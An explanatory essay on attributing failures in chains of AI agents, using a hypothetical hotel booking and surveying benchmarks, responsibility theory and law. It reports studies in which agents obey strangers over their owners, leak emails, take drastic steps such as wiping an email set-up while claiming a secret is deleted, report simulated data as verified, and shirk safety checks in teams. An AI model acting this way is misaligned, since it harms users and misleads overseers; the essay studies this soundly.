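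Specialists with the same purpose also disagree. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people experienced in debugging such systems identified the agent and the step mainly responsible for failed runs. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed on every case after discussion, so some of the disagreement may have been oversight. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several attributions can be valid at once, because there is often more than one correct way to do a task. That is true of Ana's booking, where either a check by D or a better message from A combined with a clearer offer from C would have worked.

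An agent may also act differently when it runs again. Nearly half of the failed Opus 5 group orders succeeded on a rerun with nothing changed. So if an investigator corrects one step, reruns the chain once and gets a good result, that is only weak evidence that the step caused the failure. Sardianos and colleagues instead propose rerunning the chain many times and measuring a step's causal effect by how much correcting it lowers the probability of harm.

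They also propose a number for how far the harm came from the combination of agents. If *v* is the fall in the probability of harm when an investigator removes one agent or all of them, the number is

(*v* of all agents together − the sum of *v* for each agent alone) / *v* of all agents together

In the river where 50 kg is enough to kill the fish, they survive if both companies are removed but not if only one is, so the result is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. If an investigator corrects the faults in Ana's booking instead of removing the agents, the result is (1 − 2)/1 = −1, because either B or D alone could have prevented the harm.

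It matters whether an agent is removed or corrected. The booking needed all four agents, so removing any one of them would make it look decisive, even if it was faultless. Removal also doesn't work as a measure for the nine agents that all chose resource A, because without them every job would be left undone.

In cases like that one and the late messages in the group orders, it is more useful to ask what would have prevented the result and who could have changed it. A check for unread messages would have prevented the problem with the group orders, and whoever runs the platform could add one. No single company runs all of Ana's chain, so several would have to agree on a check that covered the whole chain.

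## How often the failing agent can be found from the record

*Failure attribution* means identifying from a trace which agent made a task fail, and at which step. To test it, researchers ask experts to label failed runs, then count how often a judge, usually an AI model that reads the trace, matches their labels. *Agent-level accuracy* is the share of runs in which the judge names the right agent, and *step-level accuracy* is the share in which it names the right step.

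Suppose the trace of Ana's booking has twelve steps, and the experts decide that the booking went wrong at step 4, where B ranks the hotels. A judge that picks step 5, where B contacts C, has the right agent but the wrong step. If the judge names the right agent in six out of ten such failures, and the right step in three of those six, it scores 60% for agents and 30% for steps. An engineer needs to know the step to repair the system, while a customer deciding which company to complain to could need only the agent.

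Finding the failing agent takes people a long time. The experts in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* spent about 31 minutes on each run by a hand-built team of agents, longer than most people would spend on a hotel booking.

### Progress since 2025

Research on this question usually starts with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. Software assembled the teams of agents for 126 of them, and these runs are short, averaging about nine steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team and are mostly much longer. At first, the best method for finding the failing agent was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best method for finding the step where the failure occurred was right in 14.2%. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, put random guessing at 19.1% for the step on the short runs and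 4.2% on the long ones, so the early methods found the step about as often as chance would.

Recent models are much better at finding the failing step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave five of them Who&When transcripts and simply asked for the failing step.

| Model | Short runs, agent | Short runs, step | Long runs, agent | Long runs, step |
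|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Judging by these percentages, the test sets had only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so differences between the models mean little. Opus 5's 35.7% would be 10 runs out of 28, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. But even the lowest step score in the table, 25.0% on the harder long runs, is well above the original study's 14.2%. Specialised methods had already passed 14.2% in 2025. GraphTracer, a model trained for the task, found the step in about 44% of the short runs and 28% of the long ones, according to a comparison by Liao and colleagues.

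The newest models seem to do about as well without such specialised methods. Liao and colleagues designed a procedure that works backwards from the final error, maps how mistakes spread between agents, looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and then compares up to four candidates. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it found the faulty step in 50.0% of the short runs and 32.8% of the long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra scored slightly higher on both when asked a plain question, though it was tested on fewer runs. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three newer open-weight models in their procedure, the results got worse, possibly because they had fitted their prompts to GPT-4o.

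### What a judge misses without the inputs

Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not the full instructions and context each agent was working from. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, from April 2026, measures how much this missing information matters. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems. In Captain-Agent, a controller assembles a new team for each task, and in Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a fixed team. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, but the benchmark treats its planning and tool-using parts as separate agents. Each trace includes every agent's inputs, outputs and tool logs, along with metadata about the task and the system's design.

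With complete traces, the best method that worked from the record alone identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and metadata, those scores fell to about 54% and 17%. The inputs mattered more than the metadata for finding the step, since accuracy was 19% when only the inputs were missing and 23% when only the metadata was missing.

In Ana's booking, for example, a record of outputs would begin with A's message to B, "refundable preferred", and would not show that Ana had asked for anything stronger. It would also omit the travel company's instructions to B, the only place commission is mentioned. A reader could not find two of the four faults from that record. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers could not reliably settle at least 21% of the Who&When cases from outputs alone.

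Early mistakes were also hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the judge found the right step in 8% of cases when the failure came early in the run, 19% when it came in the middle and 52% when it came late. Most of Magentic-One's failures came early, as A's did.

Running the system again helped only a little. The judge proposed up to three suspected steps, replayed the run up to each one, changed the input so that the agent would avoid the mistake, and checked the next three steps. This raised accuracy to 66.7% in identifying the agent and 33.3% in identifying the step. Three steps can show that the run has started to go better, but not that the task would have succeeded.

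All these scores are for GPT-4o, which also had the correct answer to the task or, for software, the test results. Without this information, the method that used only the record scored 59.1% and 26.1%. The labels are also imperfect. The experts settled some of them only after discussion, so the benchmark may sometimes mark a judge wrong for an answer that one of the experts initially gave.

### Natural errors and planted ones

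*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports much higher figures from October 2026. Its judge identified the failing agent 66.8% of the time and the failing step 57.6% of the time, averaged over five sets with 1,228 failed runs in total. The judge did not have the correct answers.

BLADE, their method, estimates which earlier messages each step relied on. It then examines the most likely of these handoffs to check whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, misread it or accepted it without verification. A final judge sees the findings but may still choose any step as the point of failure. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents, and the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. The same check could catch A changing "must" to "preferred" if the trace included Ana's instruction. On the four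 sets where Guo and colleagues tested this, checking the handoffs raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over using only the estimated dependencies.

| Failed runs | Errors | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built team | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatic teams | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
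| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Step accuracy averages 42.5% on the two sets with natural errors and 67.6% on the three with planted ones. The hand-built team in Who&When is a version of Magentic-One, and BLADE's step accuracy was 31.0% on that team's natural errors, compared with 80.9% on planted errors in Magentic-One runs. Run length explains part of this difference, because BLADE scored 56.1% on planted Magentic-One runs with more than seven agent steps.

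*Who&When Pro* exactly replays the beginning of a successful run and then inserts a mistake. This makes the correct answer certain, but everything before the mistake is sound. Ana's booking didn't begin soundly, and each of its four agents got something wrong.

A planted error can also leave clues that reveal its location without any diagnosis. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs with planted errors, a progress record disagreed with the messages at the altered step. Guo and colleagues removed these clues before testing. In a study that left them in, a judge could score highly just by learning to spot the mismatch.

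For these reasons, figures from different benchmarks can't be ranked against one another. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained for the purpose scored 81.0% on finding the failing agent and 63.3% on finding the step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without that training, scored 54.3% and 32.7% on the same runs, which is good evidence that special training helps on that benchmark. BLADE and Opus 5 were tested on different failures, so these scores don't show that ASCon would beat them. The task may also differ between benchmarks. According to *DCFA* (2026), some label every error in a run, some the mistakes that set off further errors, and others only the one decisive error.

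### The first mistake or the missed check

Who&When counts an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, it takes the earliest. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, justify this choice by Occam's razor and by the tendency of one early error to cause others. TraceElephant uses the point at which failure became inevitable, and takes account of each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent responsible for checking facts misses it, the benchmark attributes the failure to the checker, because the run could still have been saved until the checker missed the error.

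The two rules can assign blame for Ana's room to different agents if, as in the main account of its causes, either A's "preferred" or C's "flexible" was enough to get the room past B.

| Rule | Agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake of any kind | A | It turned "must" into "preferred" |
| First mistake whose correction would have saved the booking (Who&When) | B | With A's wording corrected, "flexible" would still have misled B |
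| Checker that missed its chance (TraceElephant) | D, if checking the terms was its job | Ana's money was safe until D paid |

If D's only job was to pay, the failing agent under TraceElephant's rule is B, because nothing after B's choice of hotel would have stopped the booking. If C would have described the room plainly to an agent that insisted on a refund, the failing agent under Who&When's rule is A. None of these answers is C, the hotel's agent, so a benchmark that used any of the rules would mark C as a wrong answer, even though C's description was misleading.

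The choice between the rules probably matters in many cases, because later agents often have the evidence to catch a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 68 of the failed runs it examined (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Whichever agent made up the distances would probably be at fault under Who&When's rule, while the verifier would be at fault under TraceElephant's.

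*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that judges have scored badly mainly because benchmarks assume a single right answer. Three experts went through 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The study then asked models for several answers, combined them into a ranking and compared it with the experts' ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built team's runs and 0.79 on the automatic teams' runs, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

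Allowing several answers makes sense for a case like Ana's, but scoring against a single answer explains only part of the low scores. Experts who can mark as many steps as they like may disagree mostly about minor mistakes, and TraceElephant's experts agreed fairly well when they had to choose one step. The newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested did far better on Who&When's original labels, so weak models must have been part of the problem. Some disagreement may come from differences in what the experts know. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that finding the decisive step can take substantial expertise in the subject, and someone who had worked in hotels might suspect the word "flexible" sooner.

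### Ana's chances of finding the failing agent

The judges in these experiments could read what every agent had written because one group of researchers had the whole record. Ana has only A's last message and her card statement. None of the studies tested users, but she would presumably do worse than GPT-4o, which named the right agent only about 54% of the time when it had every agent's outputs. If she picked one of the four agents at random, she would be right 25% of the time.

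If A let her read its log, she would find "preferred" where she had written "must" and would reasonably blame A, because the log would not show what B and D did wrong. Anyone who investigates with only one company's records will tend to blame that company, which gives every company a reason to keep its records private.

Better models may well close much of the gap. Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1% of the long Who&When runs, even though those records lack the agents' full inputs, so missing inputs may reduce a strong judge's accuracy less than they reduced GPT-4o's. Cost is hardly an obstacle either, since Guo and colleagues put the cost of running BLADE's model on all 1,228 runs at about $1.90.

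Zheng and colleagues also found signs that models hold information about the failing step that their answers leave out. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick out the failing step from the internal activity of small open-weight models. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. They then used the parts of the model that attend most to the failing step to steer the parts that produce its answer, and the model's own score rose to 30.2%. Unlike the prompted model, however, the probe had learned from labelled Who&When runs, so some of its advantage could come from patterns in where that benchmark's mistakes tend to occur.

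A better judge still can't read records that Ana doesn't have. It might guess that commission decided B's ranking, but to rule out that B took the first offer it received, it would need B's trace or the travel company's instructions to B.

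## Who is responsible when many agents took part

Even if Ana learned which agent had ruined her booking, she could not get her money back from it, because an agent owns nothing and a court cannot order it to pay. She needs a person or company that is responsible for the agent, and "responsible" has at least four meanings here.

Someone has *causal responsibility* for a result if their conduct contributed to it. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures only this kind. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or credit. *Role responsibility* comes with a position, as a lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers before any of them is in trouble. *Legal responsibility*, or liability, means having to pay compensation or face a penalty.

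| Kind | Question | Likely answer in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whose conduct contributed? | All four agents, to different degrees |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Whoever let commission decide the ranking, and whoever chose "flexible" if they meant to mislead |
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent this? | A's provider, for passing on her condition, and the card issuer if it had promised to check terms |
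| Legal | Who must pay? | Probably the hotel or the travel company, depending on the contracts |

Who is liable and who is responsible are separate questions, so they can have different answers. An employer may have to pay for an accident that no employee could have avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook matters such as who owes an explanation. A refund would settle Ana's claim, but she would still not know whether to use the same assistant again.

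The agents have only causal responsibility, and arguably a role. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues recount in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). The bullet plays an active part in the death but has no intentions. So when someone blames A for writing "preferred", the moral question is about the people who built A or chose how it works.

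### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which is about governments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.
2. Many officials contribute, in many different ways, to what a modern state does.
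3. Most of them know only part of what is going on and could not have changed the outcome alone.
4. It is therefore difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome.

Thompson thinks it is hard to assign responsibility when many people took part, but that people give up too soon. They tend to blame either whoever is at the top or everybody equally, without examining what each person did. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), Thompson argues that officials are personally responsible more often than these habits suggest. One official can also be more responsible than another without owing a larger share of any compensation.

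Who is responsible depends largely on which excuses we accept. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it is valid, nobody is responsible, because the others it points to can use it too. A's provider and the hotel could each give Ana this excuse, since A's wording and C's were each enough to mislead B. Thompson answers it with a causal test much like the NESS test, under which neither company can use the other's mistake as an excuse.

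Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers and found many hands at four levels. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, separate groups write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. In Nissenbaum's account, the important decision behind a mishap is often made somewhere other than at its most visible cause. The visible cause of Ana's loss is D's payment, but the travel company decided to favour hotels that pay commission. Cooper and colleagues add that companies now build on ready-made AI models that are themselves the work of many hands. All four agents could run on the same model.

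The main objection is that tracing responsibility is difficult but not impossible. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harm through ready-made components a technical challenge that can be addressed. That seems right within one company, where an investigator with all the records could find out who wrote B's ranking rule and who approved it. In Ana's chain, better tracing methods would help only if the four companies had to open their records.

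Thompson also concedes that blaming individuals may not account for all of the harm. The damage from an oil spill, for example, can be greater than their combined mistakes would justify blaming them for. Ana's loss, by contrast, is so small that no one may bother to trace it. But if the same four faults affected 100,000 travellers, the total loss would be €42 million, and it would be hard to find any employee whose fault was in proportion to that.

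For such cases, Thompson proposes *design responsibility*. An organisation appoints independent, well-informed people to watch for defects in its structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they fail to do so, they are clearly to blame for the next disaster, even if others directly caused it. Thompson admits that this remedy for the problem of many hands involves even more people. It also requires an organisation that can appoint them. A marketplace that sets the terms for its members' agents could do so, but no one could if B found C on the open internet.

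### The responsibility gap

Many hands make responsible people hard to find. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that with machines that learn, there may be no responsible person to find:

1. We traditionally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does.
2. It is fair to do so only if they can predict its behaviour.
3. Nobody can in principle predict the future behaviour of a machine that goes on learning.
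4. Nobody can therefore fairly be held responsible for that behaviour, so society must either give up such machines or accept a gap.

Matthias considers giving them up unrealistic.

This argument fits A's message to B fairly well. Nobody at the company behind A chose the word "preferred", and probably nobody could have predicted that A would use it in that message. The argument fits B much less well. If the travel company told B to favour hotels that pay commission, B did what its operator wanted, and there is no gap to explain. The hotel also can't use the argument as an excuse if a manager chose the word "flexible".

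The second premise is the weak point. Thompson argues that executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. A drilling company that rewards speed should expect its crews to skip safety procedures, even if it can't predict which crew will skip which procedure. Researchers have shown repeatedly that agents drop or weaken conditions when they delegate, so a company that sells a booking assistant in late 2026 can hardly call such a mistake unforeseeable. The company could have made A copy Ana's condition word for word.

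This reply does not close the gap entirely. In Paliskara and colleagues' group orders, messages sometimes reached the buying agent too late. The first time that happened in a real product, there might be nobody who should have foreseen it. Goetze (2022) accepts that no human may be blameworthy for some harms caused by autonomous systems, but proposes *vicarious responsibility*, in which one party is responsible in some sense for another's behaviour. Parents do something like this when they apologise and pay for a window that their child has broken. Likewise, the company behind A could owe Ana an apology and a correction even if no employee was careless and nobody was to blame.

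### The moral crumple zone

A third idea concerns people who get too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), examines high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, wrote in announcing a talk by Elish that this protection comes "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

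Control in an automated system is spread over many people and machines, most of them out of sight. The human closest to an accident is easy to see and appears to be in charge, so observers who want somebody to blame settle on that person, who may have had very little control. At Three Mile Island, for example, it was easy to blame the operators and forget the misleading light in front of them.

Ana's chain has no operator, so the nearest human is Ana. If A had shown her the summary "flexible rate, 3 nights, €420" and she had tapped a button, every company could say that she approved the purchase. She would indeed have approved it, but without any control over what "flexible" meant. A company that wants to protect itself may therefore value a confirmation button even when the customer learns nothing useful from it.

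Ana could also blame the hotel's receptionist, who did not write the terms and may be unable to change them. The economist Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), calls an arrangement like this an *accountability sink*. A rule or a system makes the decision, and the customer's complaint never reaches anyone with the power to change the decision.

Sometimes the nearest human really is at fault. If A had written "This room is NON-REFUNDABLE. You asked for a refundable one. Book anyway?" and Ana had agreed, it would be fair to hold her to it. Responsibility depends on whether the person had the information, time and power to prevent the harm. Whether people really prefer to blame the nearest human when an AI was involved is a separate, empirical question.

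### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how people in the UK and the US assign responsibility between a human and an AI. Participants read a short story in which both were involved in hacking bank accounts, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, as well as how far it had caused the losses and could have foreseen them. The two parties' ratings did not have to add up to 100.

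| Story | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |
| Human asks for money, a language model plans the hacking and a tool does it | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

When a human ordered the crime, participants blamed the human more than the AI that committed it, so they were not simply blaming whoever was closest to the harm. They blamed the AI more when the human set an innocent goal and the AI chose the criminal means. But they blamed humans more than AIs in the same position. A human who chose to hack the banks got 94 for blame, while an AI that made the same choice got 74. That difference gives the moral crumple zone some support, and suggests that a human travel agent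 who had written "preferred" would be blamed more than A.

Ana's request was innocent, so the story closest to hers is the one in which the human only asks for money. Participants rated that user's blame at 50 when the story described a single AI system and at 28 when it divided the system into a language model and a tool. In another study, mentioning a developer who had skipped the safety tests also lowered the ratings of such a user but hardly changed the AI's. If these results carry over, people will blame users less as chains get longer. That would benefit Ana, but it would be less desirable when the user is a company that should have supervised its agents.

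It is far from certain that they carry over. Carro and Lagnado did not test a long chain of agents, and the two parts of the divided system acted for the same user. They also recruited the people who read about the divided system separately from those who read about the single one. The later group was older on average, so some of the fall from 50 to 28 may reflect differences between the groups. Every story also spelled out what each party had done, whereas Ana's friends, or a judge, would have to form a view without knowing that. Still, intuitions like these matter because, as Carro and Lagnado note, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense.

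### Agents that leave the problem to one another

People in groups often fail to act because each expects someone else to, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of Claude agents. They asked whether any agent treats the safety of the whole as its job, which would be role responsibility, or at least behaviour that resembles it.

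In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Every sepsis patient the program missed died in this task. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Sometimes a single agent did all the work. In the standard team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, which could not message one another.

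The teams' programs generally caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

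Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, so they found fewer of its failures. They were also less likely to try to fix the failures they found. Some ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's problem. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, but this is a correlation, and the AI model that classified the behaviours had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model, Opus 4.7.

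The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Thompson's remark about human organisations, that if everyone is responsible then no one is likely to do anything, seems to hold for these agents too.

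A booking chain could have a safety lead only if the companies agreed on one. The teams in these experiments shared a goal, a workspace and a manager, and they still let problems through. Ana's four agents share none of these, and D had no reason to treat the cancellation terms as its responsibility. But the experiments used goals that nobody could fully meet, while D could have satisfied everyone except the hotel by asking one question.

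### Agents that do not know whom they answer to

Responsibility is even harder to assign when an agent takes orders from people it does not work for. In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, a chat server and broad control of their computers (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Each agent had an *owner*, who set it up and controlled it, but most of the tests came from other people.

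The agents did much of what these outsiders asked. One handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the outsider who asked, after that person claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to give out a social security number, but disclosed it when the same outsider asked for the whole email that contained it. In another case, a researcher told an agent called Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher had twice approved a more drastic step, it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner could not use the agent's email until he reinstalled it.

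Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list five candidates without choosing among them: the researcher who made the request, the agent, Ash, that carried it out, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent such wide powers, and the company that trained the model. Separating the kinds of responsibility helps somewhat. The researcher's request and Ash's action both caused the damage. Had this not been a test, the researcher would deserve most of the blame, because they knew that the email account belonged to someone else. The owner and the developers were responsible for limiting what strangers could order the agent to do. Who would have to pay for the damage would depend on the contracts and on local law.

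Shapira and colleagues trace such failures partly to the lack of a *stakeholder model*, a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, deals with and affects. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently. If A has the same weakness, a message from C such as "rate expires in two minutes, confirm now" could influence A more than what Ana said an hour earlier. A would then be acting on the hotel's instructions with Ana's card, and both Ana and the hotel could truthfully deny having told it to accept a non-refundable room.

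The study shows that these failures can happen, but it does not show how often, because the researchers were trying to cause them and the set-up was at an early stage. Some of their attempts did not work. The agents refused to forge an email's sender, and one agent warned another about a researcher's suspicious requests.

### What the law offers Ana

Courts have had little trouble with the simplest case, in which a company's AI misinforms its own customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest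 and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply directly to the hotel if C had written "flexible" to Ana herself.

California has made the same point with AB 316, a statute in force since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This largely removes Matthias's gap as a legal defence, but defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. The company behind A could not argue in a Californian court that A acted by itself, but it could blame the hotel's wording, and the hotel could blame A.

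Ana pays in euros, so European law is more likely to apply to her. The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses one under its authority. The travel company, the hotel and the card issuer are all deployers, and any of them that built its own agent is also a provider. Ana is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not to booking a hotel. The Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and does not give Ana a claim for compensation.

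Two other European measures are more relevant to Ana's problem, but neither solves it. A revised directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, and Ana has lost only money. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability that would in some cases have let courts presume a causal link and order companies to disclose evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Ana therefore has to rely on ordinary national law about contracts and misleading statements.

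Contracts can also move the loss back to the customer. Nissenbaum listed "ownership without liability" among the barriers to accountability: software companies keep the rights to their products but disclaim responsibility for the results in their terms of service. The terms for an assistant like A might bind the user to every purchase it makes and cap the provider's liability at the price of a month's subscription. EU law gives consumers some protection, because standard terms that are seriously unfair to them do not bind them. A small firm that used A to book rooms for its staff would usually have less protection.

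### Someone is liable, but who?

One view is that there is no gap in responsibility. Agents are not legal persons, so the companies and people who use them must answer for what the agents do, and *Moffatt* shows that courts will enforce this. The opposite view is that a chain across several companies leaves the victim with nobody to hold to account.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that US law has a gap. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it. The developer can reply that the product has many legitimate uses. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that systems of several agents turn the responsibility gap into an "accountability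 chasm". They propose that courts examine the human choices behind the agents, using evidence such as the goals an agent pursued and the safeguards it had.

Courts might well be less generous to the user and the developer than this example assumes. But the example still shows that "someone is always liable" is too strong, because much of the law requires fault, knowledge or control, and everyone involved may lack them. Ana is better placed than the copyright owners. She paid €420 for a room, somebody received the money, and somebody described the room or passed the description on. At least one company very likely owes her something.

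Ana can still lose, because in most civil cases the claimant has to show that a particular defendant is more likely than not to be liable. Suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the four companies is liable, and that on Ana's evidence the chances are 40% for the hotel, 30% for the travel company, 20% for the company behind A and 10% for the card issuer. None of these is above 50%, so she would lose against each company, even though one of them is liable. The two views are therefore compatible, because one is about who is liable and the other is about what the victim can prove.

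Moffatt did not have this difficulty, because the case involved one company and one website, and Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Ana has never seen the message in which C called the room "flexible", and she may not know that C exists. A lawyer could perhaps obtain the messages from all four companies, but that would cost far more than €420.

The law can deal with this by deciding in advance who must answer for a harm, regardless of who was at fault. Cooper and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, point out that the accountable party may be the one best able to pay or to explain, rather than the one that did the harm. European travel law already works this way for package holidays. The company that sells the package is liable if the hotel or airline fails to provide what the contract promised, so the customer needs to know only who sold the holiday.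 The seller can then try to recover the money from the hotel or airline.

A single hotel room is not a package, so the rule doesn't help Ana. A similar rule for agents could make the company behind A, or the one that took the booking, refund any purchase that breaks a condition the user clearly stated. That company would have a strong reason to write "must" in its messages and to deal only with agents that keep proper records. It would also raise its prices to cover the refunds, and it might refuse to work with small hotels that could not pay it back. Ana would still have to show that she had asked for a refundable room, which she could do if A had kept her original message.

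## What makes a chain of agents auditable

A's copy of Ana's message would help her only if the other companies trusted it, and they might not, because the company behind A could have altered the copy after she complained. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three ideas. *Accountability* is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether a system followed its rules and, if not, who was responsible. A system has *auditability* if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. *Auditing* is the work, from reconstructing events to assigning responsibility. The card issuer could hire an excellent auditor and still learn nothing about D's payment if D had kept no record of it.

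Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This almost follows from their definitions. The claim is less true if accountability means only that somebody has to pay, as the seller of a package holiday must even if nobody can reconstruct what went wrong. But the seller still needs records to recover the money from the company at fault, and an engineer needs them to prevent the same failure for the next customer.

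### Five conditions

Nian and colleagues describe an audit as ending in a verdict with five parts: what action was taken, in what context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted. Each part depends on a different condition.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What the records of Ana's booking would have to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The exact text of every handoff, C's offer and D's payment |
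| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The hotels B passed over, any failed attempts, and whether D began a check |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Ana's condition and the hotel's cancellation terms |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The links from Ana to A, B, C and D, with the company behind each |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

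A log can include an action without enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct it. If B's log records only that B contacted C, an auditor can't tell from it that C wrote "flexible".

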